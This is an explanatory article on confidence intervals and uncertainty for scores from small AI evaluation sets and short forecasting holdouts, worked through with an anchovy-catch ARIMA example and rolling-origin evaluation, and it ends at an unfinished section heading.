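# Reporting uncertainty for scores from very small evaluation sets

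## What a score from a few items measures

An evaluation set is a collection of questions, tasks or problems, called items, that researchers use to test an AI model. They usually summarize the results as a pass rate, the share of items the model got right. Forecasters run a similar test when they hold back the last part of a time series, called the holdout, and compare their forecasts with it. In both fields, people choose models and methods based on tests that may have a couple of dozen observations or fewer.

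Suppose a model answers 16 of 20 questions correctly. Its 80% pass rate describes those 20 answers exactly, but most readers want to know how the model will do on other questions of the same kind. A model that gets 65% of such questions right in the long run will still score 16 or more on about 12% of 20-question sets, and a model that gets 90% right will score 16 or fewer on about 13% of them. A score of 16 out of 20 would therefore not be unusual for either model.

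Suppose a reader began with no opinion and treated every long-run success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After seeing 16 successes and 4 failures, that reader should put the chance of success on the 21st question at 17/22, or 77%. This is the average of the distribution that Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend for pass rates, and it is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real ones. The best single estimate is therefore close to the observed score of 80%, but 20 questions are too few to tell whether the long-run rate is 65% or 90%.

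Chance affects the score in two ways. A different set of 20 questions might have been harder. Most models also don't give the same answer every time, so a second attempt at the same 20 questions might have produced a score of 15 or 17.

### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

Imagine that someone writes 20 fresh questions of the same kind, tests the model on them, and keeps repeating this. The scores scatter around the long-run rate, and the standard error is the typical distance between one of those scores and that rate. For a pass rate $p$ on $n$ independent items, with one attempt at each, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the textbook formula:

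$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $n = 20$ this comes to 0.089, or about 9 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a rule whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of such repetitions. The simplest rule takes the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which in this case gives a range from 62% to 98%. The 95% describes the rule over many repetitions, not the probability that the true rate lies between 62% and 98%, although Bowyer and colleagues note that this misreading is common.

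A rule's coverage is how often its intervals actually contain the true rate, which can differ from the advertised 95%. If the model's true rate is 80%, the simple rule's interval contains it whenever the model gets between 12 and 18 of the 20 questions right, which happens about 92% of the time. Other rules come closer to 95% on small sets.

The table gives the half-width of the simple interval, which is the distance from the score to either end. The values are for a pass rate of 50%, where the interval is widest.

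| Items | Standard error at p = 0.5 | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 points | 31 points |
| 20 | 11 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 7 points | 14 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 10 points |
| 500 | 2 points | 4 points |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many items, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of items. A half-width of 5 points takes about 384 items. On a 20-item set, a single answer moves the score by 5 points.

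These widths are large compared with the differences people usually care about. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to SemEval-2020 Task 1, a contest for programs that detect changes in the meaning of words. The English part has 37 target words, so the half-width at a 50% score is 16 points. Many of the competing systems have similar scores, so some of their ranking may well be noise. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for this kind of analysis, a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise even on a benchmark of a few thousand items, and the usual practice has been to report the score with no error bar.

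When items are scored on a scale rather than as pass or fail, the standard error is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark that also has 37 questions, found a standard deviation of 0.89 across questions, which gives a standard error of 0.15. The benchmark compares models with people but tested only five people, which adds a source of random error that a simple pass rate doesn't have. The best estimate put GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance. After allowing for the small samples of questions and people, and for variation between runs, the researchers could say with 95% confidence only that it was at the 86th percentile or higher.

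### Luck in the items and luck in the attempts

Miller treats the items in a test as random draws from an endless, unseen population of possible questions, which Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calls the "question universe". (An evaluator who cares only about the exact items in the set has a different target and needs a different interval.) He then splits the score on each item into two parts. One is the average the model would reach if it attempted that item endlessly. The other is the luck of the particular attempt. The variance of the overall score, which is the square of its standard error, splits the same way:

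$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

Here $\text{Var}(x)$ measures how much the model's average success differs from item to item, and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ measures how much its result varies between attempts at the same item. Adding items shrinks both terms. Having the model attempt every item $K$ times divides only the second term by $K$.

Miller considers a case where the model's probability of answering each item correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between items is then 1/12, and the average variance between attempts at the same item is 1/6. With 20 items and one attempt at each, the standard error is 11 points. Making four attempts at each item reduces it to 8 points, but so does using 40 items with one attempt at each, which takes half as many attempts in total. More attempts at the original 20 items cannot reduce it below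 about 6.5 points.

How the variance divides depends heavily on the model and the tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer use. In the standard set-up, the model solved 42 tasks in all five runs and two tasks in four runs. It never fully solved the other six. The average pass rate was 87.2%, which is an imprecise estimate for computer tasks in general even though the five totals were nearly identical. The formula for a single run gives a half-width of 9.3 points, and using all five runs narrows it only to 9.1, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from which 50 tasks were in the set.

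*AgentLens* (2026) found nearly the opposite with GLM-5.1, a mid-range model that the researchers picked because they expected it to be erratic. Of 32 test points, the model passed 15 in all five runs, failed one in all five, and had mixed results on 16. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) falls in between. Repeated runs of Anthropic's Sonnet on 87 tasks gave a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, so about 22% of the variation in the recorded scores came from which run was saved. Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time.

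A stable total can hide many changes in individual outcomes. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini worked from screen images alone and passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs. Yet 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome between the runs, with 24 going from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass.

Total scores can also change from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. If a developer runs a new agent once and finds an improvement of 2 or 3 points, that improvement could be due to chance alone.

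An error bar therefore means little unless readers know which kind of chance it includes. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 engineering tasks with five runs of each, reports the two kinds separately. Its headline interval comes from the spread of scores across tasks, and a second interval comes from the spread of the five run totals. For the Astra results above, the second method gives a half-width between 1 and 1.6 points, depending on whether the two stray failures fell in the same run, while the task-based method gives 9 points. Both are correct, but the smaller one covers only how much Astra's score would vary if it took the same 50-task test again.

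### How a forecast check differs

A forecast check measures the size of each error, often for very few observations. *Testing forecast accuracy* describes a case in which Stergiou and Christou fitted models to fisheries data from 1964 to 1987 and tested the forecasts against two observations, one for 1988 and one for 1989.

The formula for pass rates doesn't apply to error sizes, because it relies on the pass rate $p$ determining the variance, $p(1-p)$. The same average error can come from errors with very different spreads. An average miss of 5% could come from two misses of 5%, or from a perfect forecast followed by a miss of 10%, and the forecaster has to estimate the spread from the same two errors used to calculate the average.

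The years 1988 and 1989 are the last two in the series, not a random sample, so if they were unusually calm, every method will look better than it should. The 1989 forecast was also made two years ahead and the 1988 forecast only one, so the two errors do not measure quite the same thing.

Forecast errors in neighbouring years tend to be positively correlated. A forecaster at the end of 1987 cannot foresee a shock in 1988, and if its effects last, the shock causes errors in the forecasts for both 1988 and 1989. Even an ideal method has correlated errors when it is used to forecast more than one period ahead. If the two errors have equal variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is $\sigma^2(1+\rho)/2$. With a correlation of 0.5, two years of test data carry as much information as 1.33 independent observations.

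### Errors that no interval shows

More items reduce chance error but not bias, which pushes every repetition of the test in the same direction. If one in ten answer keys is wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores 18 out of 20, and the interval around that 90% is wide enough to include the true score of 100%. On 500 items with the same share of bad keys, the model scores 450, and the 95% interval runs from 87.4% to 92.6%, which is more precise but excludes the true score. Readers can't detect this bias from the scores alone, because the interval depends on how much the scores vary, and bias can shift all of them without changing that.

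If test questions leak into a model's training data, the model can score well on them by recall but will score lower on new ones. Evaluators have to address this in how they run the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme of independent evaluations on blind data for this purpose.

Prompts and settings can matter more than all the chance error put together. Bjarnason and colleagues changed only the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and one agent's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. In each condition the standard deviation between runs was 1.0 point, so either figure on its own would have looked solid. Some evaluators lower the temperature on purpose to get steadier scores. Miller advises against it, and shows with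 a made-up true/false test that the change can shift a model's expected score from 67% to 75% with no change in the model. (It did not even bring steadiness in the coding experiments, where runs at temperature zero still differed.)

The choice of items can also introduce bias. The organisers of the SemEval contest searched historical dictionaries for words that seemed to have changed, then matched them with comparison words. The test words were therefore not a random sample of English. A 16-point half-width assumes random sampling, so it may understate how far the score lies from performance on ordinary vocabulary.

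Results on individual items sometimes reveal a fault that the interval does not show. NIST's *New Report* describes a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty from the results of 22 language models. An odd estimate can be a reason to check that question. This method requires results from many models and a person to read the question.

### Why the sets are small

Writing more questions would help, and people have done so for school-level material, but harder material often requires experts. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a set of 510 contracts annotated by law students and experienced attorneys at an estimated cost of $2 million, or nearly $4,000 per contract. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the original FrontierMath, which had about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Other sets are small because they reuse existing material.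 Each paper of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, has 15 problems, and MLE-bench consists of 75 past data-science competitions.

Long tasks also take a lot of compute to run. The coding experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) over 60,000 attempts, or roughly 426,000 per attempt. An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between more items and more attempts per item.

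Money often cannot buy a longer time series. *ShoTS Forecasting*, on management research, notes that a new business or product has only a short history, and that forecasters may have to work with limited data in unstable times. The usual advice, which comes from Rob Hyndman's textbook and is repeated in SAS's *Rob Hyndman on measuring forecast accuracy* (2016), is to hold back about 20% of the series, and at least as many periods as the forecast will look ahead. For ten years of annual data, 20% is two years. Hyndman thinks some series are too short to hold back even this much. In R-bloggers' *Fitting models to short time series*, he suggests comparing models by the AIC instead, which rewards a close fit, penalises extra parameters and needs no holdout.

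## A fisheries forecast checked against two years of data

Annual fish landings provide one new observation a year. For *Modeling and Forecasting Annual Fisheries Catches*, Stergiou and Christou (1996) had 26 years of data for each of 16 species or species groups caught in Greek waters. They compared eight forecasting techniques on 32 measures of accuracy, with only 1988 and 1989 as test years. An online book that teaches forecasting with the programming language R reworks part of the study, beginning with FishForecast's *Stergiou and Christou 1996*. The book prints the two forecast errors, so readers can check every step from those errors to the final ranking.

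### The series and its two errors

The example series is the anchovy catch, which FishForecast's *The landings data and covariates* gives as the logarithm of metric tons. A value of 10 stands for about 22,000 tonnes, and a difference of 0.1 for about 10%. The accuracy figures are in FishForecast's *Measures of forecast accuracy*, which mostly calls the series just training data and test data. Its forecasts for the two years, 10.03216 and 10.09625, match to the last decimal those in the worked anchovy example of FishForecast's *Forecasting*. (Elsewhere the book prints identical results for sardine. The likely reason is in the package documentation, FishForecast (2021), where the code builds the sardine series out of anchovy figures.)

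R's automatic search selected an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with drift. In this model, each year's change in log landings is a constant rise (the drift) plus a random shock, minus part of the previous year's shock. FishForecast's *Fitting ARIMA models* gives a drift of 0.064, or growth of nearly 7% a year, and a coefficient of −0.573 on the previous year's shock. So 57% of any shock disappears the following year and the other 43% is permanent.

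The model forecast a slight fall from the 1987 catch and then a partial recovery, but the catch dropped sharply in both years.

| Year | Forecast (log) | Actual (log) | Error | Forecast (tonnes) | Actual (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 10.032 | 9.862 | −0.170 | 22,700 | 19,200 |
| 1989 | 10.096 | 9.602 | −0.494 | 24,300 | 14,800 |

### Turning errors into one number

Write $y_t$ for the actual value in year $t$ and $e_t$ for the error, actual minus forecast. With $n$ test errors and $T$ years of training data, the common summaries are the mean error (ME), mean absolute error (MAE), root mean squared error (RMSE), mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) and mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

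$$\text{ME} = \frac{1}{n}\sum e_t \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum |e_t| \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum e_t^2}$$

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum \left|\frac{e_t}{y_t}\right| \qquad \text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|y_t - y_{t-1}|}$$

For the anchovy forecasts, the MAE is (0.170 + 0.494)/2 = 0.332. The squared errors, 0.029 and 0.245, average 0.137, so the RMSE is √0.137 = 0.370.

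The ME is −0.332, the same as the MAE apart from the sign, because both forecasts were too high. The ME measures bias. If a method forecasts too high one year and too low the next, its ME can be zero however large the errors are, so measuring accuracy requires one of the other four measures.

RMSE gives large errors extra weight. The 1989 miss accounts for 74% of the total absolute error here but 89% of the total squared error. The effect can be extreme when researchers pool many series. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* cites Chatfield's re-examination of the M-Competition, which compared forecasting methods on 1001 series. Chatfield found that five of those series dominated the RMSE rankings. This is partly because a series counted in millions produces bigger errors than one counted in dozens. MAE also keeps the units of the data, so averaging it over unlike series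 makes no sense either.

MAPE removes the units by dividing each error by the actual value, so a small error becomes a very large percentage when the actual value is close to zero. MAPE also needs data with a meaningful zero, as *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* points out, and logarithms don't have one. The book's MAPE for anchovy, computed on logarithms, is 3.4%. If the Greek statisticians had recorded kilograms instead of tonnes, every logarithm would be 6.9 higher and the errors would be the same, but the MAPE would be 2.0%. In tonnes, the forecasts missed by 19% and 64% of the actual catch, an average of 41%. Even in tonnes, MAPE penalizes high forecasts more than low ones. A forecast of 24,300 tonnes against a catch of 14,800 is a 64% error, but swapping the two numbers reduces it to 39%.

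*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) proposed scaled errors as the standard instead. The denominator of the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is the mean absolute error (MAE), over the training data, of a naive forecast that next year will be the same as this year. FishForecast's *Metrics* lists a training MAE of 0.1439 and a training MASE of 0.7698, so the denominator is 0.1439/0.7698 = 0.187. The test MAE is 0.332, which gives a test MASE of 0.332/0.187 = 1.78.

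This MASE is scaled by one-year changes in the catch before 1988, so it doesn't quite show that the forecast did worse than a naive one would have on the test years. The test includes a forecast made two years ahead, over a period when the catch dropped sharply. A naive forecast with drift added scored about 2.6 on the same two years. MASE will also be high whenever a calm training period precedes a turbulent test, and it is undefined for a series that never changed during training.

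### A ranking from two years

The book's comparison table does not include the model that produced the errors above. It lists ARIMA(0,1,1) *without* drift, with an MAE of 0.293; ARIMA(1,1,0), in which each change depends on the previous change, at 0.309; and a model labelled "naive", which is the last observed value plus drift, at 0.483. FishForecast's *Forecast performance* also tests exponential smoothing with a trend, which gives recent years more weight than distant ones, on the same two years. The table below includes all five models. The average forecasts, the half-widths and three of the MASE values are calculated from the printed errors.

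| Model | Average forecast (log) | MAE | MASE | 95% half-width for the MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(0,1,1), no drift | 10.02 | 0.293 | 1.57 | 1.7 |
| ARIMA(1,1,0), no drift | 10.04 | 0.309 | 1.65 | 1.8 |
| ARIMA(0,1,1) with drift | 10.06 | 0.332 | 1.78 | 2.1 |
| Naive with drift | 10.21 | 0.483 | 2.58 | 2.1 |
| Exponential smoothing with trend | 10.23 | 0.500 | 2.68 | 2.5 |

The half-widths come from the $t$ interval, which is the MAE plus or minus $t \times s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the absolute errors. The multiplier $t$ replaces the usual 1.96 because a small sample gives only a rough estimate of $s$. It is 2.6 for six errors and 12.7 for two. The top model's two absolute errors were 0.163 and 0.423, so $s$ is 0.184, the standard error is 0.130 and the half-width is 1.65. An MAE can't be negative, so the interval runs from 0 to 1.94. In tonnes, that means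 anything from perfect forecasts to forecasts typically wrong by a factor of seven.

The largest gap between any two models in the table is 0.21. Absolute errors are not normally distributed, and errors from neighbouring years are not independent, so 1.65 is only a rough guide to the size of the problem. Comparing two models by the difference between their errors in each year would be fairer, since the same bad luck affected them all, but with two differences the multiplier is still 12.7.

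A simpler reason not to trust the order is that every model's forecasts were too high in both years. Each MAE is therefore the model's average forecast minus the average actual value of 9.73, and the ranking lists the models from lowest average forecast to highest. If the catch had exceeded all the forecasts in both years, the ranking of the five models would have been reversed.

Stergiou and Christou's full results don't support the book's ranking either. No technique was best for all 16 catches. Simple exponential smoothing did well most often, the naive forecast was also among the better methods, and ARIMA was among the poorest. Multiple regression fitted the years up to 1987 better than almost any other technique but forecast badly. Sixteen species provide much more evidence than one, but not 16 times as much, because a year of bad weather or a change in fishing effort can affect many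 catches at once.

### How far an RMSE can lie from the truth

If the errors are independent and normal with mean zero, there is an exact interval for the RMSE. Call the true value $\sigma$. Then $n \times \text{RMSE}^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of $n$ squared standard normal values. Rearranging gives the 95% interval:

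$$\text{RMSE}\sqrt{\frac{n}{\chi^2_{0.975,\,n}}} \;\le\; \sigma \;\le\; \text{RMSE}\sqrt{\frac{n}{\chi^2_{0.025,\,n}}}$$

The two square roots depend only on the number of errors, so one table serves for any series.

| Independent errors | Lower end, as a multiple of the observed RMSE | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 6.28 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 2.20 |
| 12 | 0.72 | 1.65 |
| 24 | 0.78 | 1.39 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 1.24 |

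With six errors, the true RMSE could be anywhere from a third lower than the observed value to more than twice as high. The range extends further above the observed value because a poor method can easily have a few small errors by luck.

For the anchovy model with drift, the observed RMSE of 0.370 gives a range from 0.19 to 2.32. The model's estimate of the shocks implies an RMSE of about 0.20 over these two years. The observed RMSE is nearly double that, but 0.20 is still just inside the range, so two errors are too few to show that the model forecast worse than expected from its training data.

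All of this assumes that the errors are independent, which is not true of errors in forecasts made from a single cut-off date. In the anchovy model, 43% of the 1988 shock carries over into the 1989 error, so the correlation between the two errors is $0.427/\sqrt{1+0.427^2}$, or 0.39. An unbiased method would miss in the same direction in both years about 63% of the time, so two negative errors are weak evidence that the model forecasts too high in general.

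Longer holdouts suffer more. Suppose that landings followed a random walk, in which every shock lasts for good. The error of a forecast $k$ years ahead is then the sum of $k$ yearly shocks, and the first year's shock is part of all of them. If $C_{jk}$ is the covariance between the errors $j$ and $k$ years ahead, the errors carry as much information about the RMSE as this number of independent ones:

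$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j C_{jj}\right)^2}{\sum_{j,k} C_{jk}^2}$$

For a random walk, $C_{jk}$ is the variance of one shock times the smaller of $j$ and $k$, so a six-year holdout is equivalent to $21^2/301$, or about 1.5, independent errors. The interval from 0.64 to 2.20 would be much too narrow for that holdout.

Two test errors are too few to estimate the correlation. R prints an autocorrelation of −0.5 for the test errors of both the ARIMA model and exponential smoothing, because the formula gives −0.5 for any two different numbers.

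### Prediction intervals

FishForecast reports prediction intervals for the catch, but no intervals for the MAE or RMSE. A prediction interval is a range for a future observation. The ARIMA model's 95% interval for 1989 was 9.69 to 10.50 on the log scale, or roughly 16,000 to 36,000 tonnes. An interval on the MAE or RMSE is a range for the method's long-run accuracy. Its width shrinks towards zero as test years are added, but the width of a prediction interval does not, because next year's shock stays unpredictable.

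The prediction interval comes from the model and the training data, so R would have printed the same range without a test. There are also only two observations for checking whether such ranges are wide enough. The 1988 catch fell inside its 95% interval, but the 1989 catch, at 9.60, fell below its interval. If the intervals were correct and the two years independent, at least one miss would happen about 10% of the time, so this miss is only weak evidence that the intervals are too narrow.

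### How long the holdout should be

A holdout should usually be about 20% of the data and at least as long as the forecast horizon, according to *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of a forecasting textbook.

The horizon rule ensures that the test includes the hardest forecast the method will have to make, but it guarantees only one error at that horizon. The anchovy test satisfies the rule for two-year forecasts, but its only evidence about forecasting two years ahead is one error of −0.494.

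The anchovy test held out two years of data, well short of the five that the 20% rule requires for a 26-year series. With five independent forecast errors, the true RMSE would lie between 0.62 and 2.45 times the observed one, a much narrower range than two errors give, although errors from a single cut-off date would narrow it less. Holding out five years would also leave 21 years for fitting the model instead of 24, and would exclude the most recent years, which are often the most relevant. Repeating the check from successive cut-off dates, known as rolling-origin evaluation, produces more forecast errors from the same series.

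SAS's *Assessing the Accuracy of the Models*, a software guide updated in March 2026, suggests reserving two stretches of data, one for choosing the model and a later one for measuring the chosen model's accuracy. The second stretch is needed because if a forecaster tries five models and keeps the one with the lowest error, luck has probably helped that model, and its error on those years will understate the error to expect on new data. SAS's example has 72 months of data, so reserving 12 for each purpose leaves 48 for fitting. Annual series are rarely long enough for this, and the guide acknowledges that some series are too short for any useful holdout.

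The same guide calls a choice of model robust with respect to the measure if the same model is best on both MAPE and RMSE. In the book's anchovy table, one model is best on both, and also on MAE. But all three measures are calculated from the same two errors, so their agreement is no evidence of how the models would have done in another two years.

### Doing without a holdout

For series with no observations to spare, another textbook section, *Forecasting very short time series*, recommends the AICc, a version of the AIC with a stronger penalty for small samples:

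$$\text{AICc} = -2\log L + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{N-k-1}$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood (how probable the observed data are under the model), $k$ is the number of estimated parameters and $N$ is the number of observations. A lower total is better. The anchovy model with drift has a log-likelihood of 6.5, three parameters (the drift, the carry-over and the variance of the shocks) and 23 yearly changes to fit, so its total is −13.0 + 6 + 1.3 = −5.7.

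Without drift, the AICc is −1.4, which is 4.3 points higher than with drift. By FishForecast's rule of thumb, models within 2 points of each other are about equally well supported, so this gap favours drift fairly clearly. In the two-year test, however, the model without drift had the lower MAE, at 0.293 compared with 0.332.

The AICc is stronger evidence here than the two-year test. It uses all 23 changes, and the estimated drift of 0.064 has a standard error of 0.017, so the growth up to 1987 is unlikely to be due to chance. The two versions of the model gave nearly the same forecast for 1988 and differed by only 0.07 for 1989, so the test result depended on whether the 1989 catch was high or low.

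Still, the AICc has limits that a holdout doesn't. The textbook describes it as a proxy for the squared error of forecasts one step ahead, so it doesn't check longer forecasts. It ranks models without measuring the size of their errors, so a fisheries manager can't use it to judge whether to expect a miss of 5% or 50%. And if growth really did end in 1988, no calculation on data up to 1987 could have shown it. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, tells forecasters not to choose a time-series model by how well it fits the data used to build it. The AICc partly meets that objection because its penalty for extra parameters stops a complicated model from winning just by fitting noise. The textbook reports that the AICc tends to select very simple models for short series.

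### An interval on the error measure

Armstrong also lists a large sample of forecast errors among the accepted principles of testing, and says that forecasters often violate such principles, even in academic work. Training slides from DHIS2, a health-data platform, list evaluation on too little data as a pitfall that leads to unreliable results. This is good advice, but a forecaster who has only two errors and cannot get more still needs to know what to report alongside the MAE.

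FishForecast gives no interval for any of its error measures. SAS's software guide tells the forecaster to pick the model with the best "statistic of fit", also without an interval. Yohou's *How to Handle Short Series*, a help page for a forecasting library, recommends cutting the number of test periods to two when data are scarce, but warns that this loses the variance estimate that more periods would provide.

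Gaps in the theory may be partly to blame. Aue and Burman wrote in *Estimation of prediction error in time series* that the field had no fully established method for estimating this error, possibly because exact formulas are so hard to derive outside simple cases. The chi-square interval needs assumptions that most holdouts don't meet, but reporting a range that is somewhat too narrow is still more honest than reporting 0.370 alone.

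Kunst (2008), in *Cross Validation of Prediction Models for Seasonal Time Series by Parametric Bootstrapping*, suggests a simulation. The forecaster treats each candidate model in turn as the true one, generates many artificial series from it, and has all the candidates forecast them. The results show how often the forecaster would pick the right model using a two-year holdout.

For anchovy, a small version of this can be done by hand. Suppose the ARIMA model with drift is exactly right and both sets of fitted forecasts stay fixed. The model with drift then wins the two-year test roughly whenever the 1989 catch is above 10.06, halfway between the two forecasts for that year. Under that model, the chance of this is about 57%, so the correct model would lose the test about 43% of the time.

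## Choosing a forecasting method from short test periods

The anchovy forecasts all came from a single cut-off date. Rolling-origin evaluation uses several, which yields more errors from the same series.

### Rolling-origin evaluation on 48 months

Take a monthly series with 48 observations and use 36 of them for the first fit.

1. Fit the model to months 1 to 36, forecast month 37 and record the error.
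2. Add month 37 to the training data, refit the model, forecast month 38 and record that error.
3. Carry on until the model, now fitted to months 1 to 47, has forecast month 48.
4. Summarise the 12 errors with an MAE or RMSE.

The forecaster can also drop the oldest month each time, so the training data always cover 36 months. This suits a series whose behaviour changes, but every fit uses less data. *lassopack* (2019), which describes a regression package for the statistics program Stata, illustrates both versions.

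Longer horizons leave fewer forecast errors to measure, because the last few cut-offs have no observation far enough ahead to check against. In this series, a forecast $h$ months ahead gives $13-h$ errors. The last column below shows the equivalent number of independent errors, calculated with the formula from the fisheries case and again assuming that the series is a random walk.

| Months ahead | Last cut-off | Errors | Equivalent independent errors |
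|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 47 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | Month 45 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 6 | Month 42 | 7 | 2.2 |
| 12 | Month 36 | 1 | 1 |

The errors of consecutive forecasts overlap. A forecast of month 39 made at the end of month 36 misses the shocks of months 37, 38 and 39. The forecast of month 40, made a month later, misses those of months 38, 39 and 40. The two errors share two of their three shocks, so their correlation is 2/3.

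The one-month forecasts give at most 12 independent errors. All the fits share the first 36 months of data, so a model that gets the trend wrong at one cut-off will probably get it wrong at the others. Moving the cut-off is still much better than keeping it at month 36, which also gives 12 errors (one for each horizon from 1 to 12 months), but these are equivalent to only about 1.5 independent errors.

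Keeping every forecast at every horizon gives 78 errors to average, but all of them come from the same 12 months. A report should therefore give the number of test months as well as the number of errors.

### How often a test picks the best model

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, measured how well tests of this kind work for choosing between models. In an experiment published in 2020, the group had instead measured how close an estimated error comes to the error on later data. They took 174 real series of at least 500 observations and hid the last 30% of each. They estimated the RMSE of three learning algorithms in 11 ways on the first 70%, then compared the estimates with the RMSE on the hidden part.

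For the 97 stationary series, whose mean, variance and autocorrelation stay the same over time, the best estimation method was blocked cross-validation, which cuts the series into consecutive blocks and tests on each in turn. For the other 77, it was a holdout repeated over ten randomly placed test periods. The repeated holdout beat a single holdout in both groups. In a further test on 90 of the series, increasing the data available for estimation from 100 observations to several hundred hardly changed the ranking of the methods.

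The 2021 experiment used 3,111 series, of which 2,937 were daily series from the M4 forecasting competition. The researchers compared 50 models on the first 70% of each series, in ten different ways. Each time they took the model with the lowest estimated error and calculated how much accuracy it lost against the model that turned out best on the last 30%:

$$\text{loss} = 100 \times \frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{chosen}} - \text{RMSE}_{\text{best}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{best}}}$$

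The table has five of the ten. "Shorter" series have fewer than 1,000 observations, though never fewer than 500.

| Way of testing | Best model chosen | Loss, all 3,111 series | Loss, 371 shorter series | Loss, 2,740 longer series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked cross-validation | 10% | 0.29% | 1.34% | 0.25% |
| Rolling origin, in blocks | 9% | 0.28% | 1.39% | 0.24% |
| Shuffled cross-validation | 9% | 0.32% | 1.30% | 0.29% |
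| Repeated holdout | 8% | 0.35% | 1.40% | 0.30% |
| Single holdout | 7% | 0.58% | 2.25% | 0.51% |

All of these tests do better than picking a model at random, which would find the best one 2% of the time, but they still miss it at least nine times in ten. These misses matter less than the rate suggests, because the 50 models were versions of 11 algorithms with different settings, and many of them probably forecast almost equally well. Which model does best is also partly a matter of luck, since the hidden part of a 500-day series has only 150 observations. Even a forecaster who knew every model's long-run accuracy would fail to pick the best one on some of those series.

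The loss is the more useful result, and it was four to six times as large for the shorter series. Cerqueira and colleagues describe these averages as medians and the spread around them as the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For a single holdout on the shorter series, that range is 5.77 percentage points. Losses can't be negative, so the loss must have been 5.77% or more for at least a quarter of those series.

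None of this was tested on data as short as 48 months or 26 years. The pattern suggests that losses would be even larger at those lengths, although they also depend on which models are being compared. The clearest practical lesson is to avoid relying on a single holdout.

A test that estimates errors poorly can still rank models well. Shuffled cross-validation gave the worst error estimates in the 2020 experiment, but it came within 0.04 points of the best methods for choosing a model. If a test makes every model look 10% better than it is, the ranking doesn't change. A forecaster could reasonably choose a model by cross-validation and still need a different test to estimate how large its errors will be.

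### When ordinary cross-validation is defensible

Ordinary $K$-fold cross-validation shuffles the observations, divides them into $K$ groups and predicts each group with a model fitted to the others. This uses every observation for testing, which is attractive when there are only 48. The drawback is that a model may be fitted to data from December and then used to predict November.

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, showed that cross-validation with shuffled data can be valid for purely autoregressive models, which forecast a series only from its own past values. The main conditions are that the series is stationary and that the model's errors are uncorrelated. If the model includes all the past values that matter, the part of each observation it cannot predict is unrelated to the errors in the training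 data, so shuffling reveals nothing about it. But if the model omits a past value that matters, its errors in neighbouring months are correlated, and the months on either side of a test month then carry information about its error that a real forecaster would not have.

It is therefore safer to include too many past values than too few, and *lassopack* notes that cross-validation can be used on such overfitted models if nothing else is badly wrong with them. This is a serious drawback in a short series, because each extra past value leaves one fewer observation to fit and adds one parameter to estimate. A short series also makes it hard to check whether the errors are uncorrelated. With 48 errors, an autocorrelation has to exceed about 0.28 in size to be distinguishable from chance.

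Stationarity matters just as much. *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* (Schnaubelt, 2019) compares validation methods on simulated series. Cross-validation gave the most accurate error estimates when the underlying process stayed the same, but it did considerably worse than tests that respect time order when the process slowly changed. Shuffled cross-validation also did worst on daily prices of S&P 500 shares from 1990 to 2015, where the gap between the two kinds of test was around 10% of the error estimate.

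The most obvious misuse is to cut one recording into many short windows and shuffle them, so that windows from the same recording end up in both the training and test data. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) warns against this and cites work on wind-speed forecasting by Şahin and colleagues, in which accuracy differed by 20.5% between a proper and an improper design.

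Rolling-origin evaluation is the better default for a short series that may be changing. Nobody can establish from 48 months of data that a series is stationary, and the anchovy catch clearly wasn't, since it grew for years and then fell sharply.

### Testing whether two methods really differ

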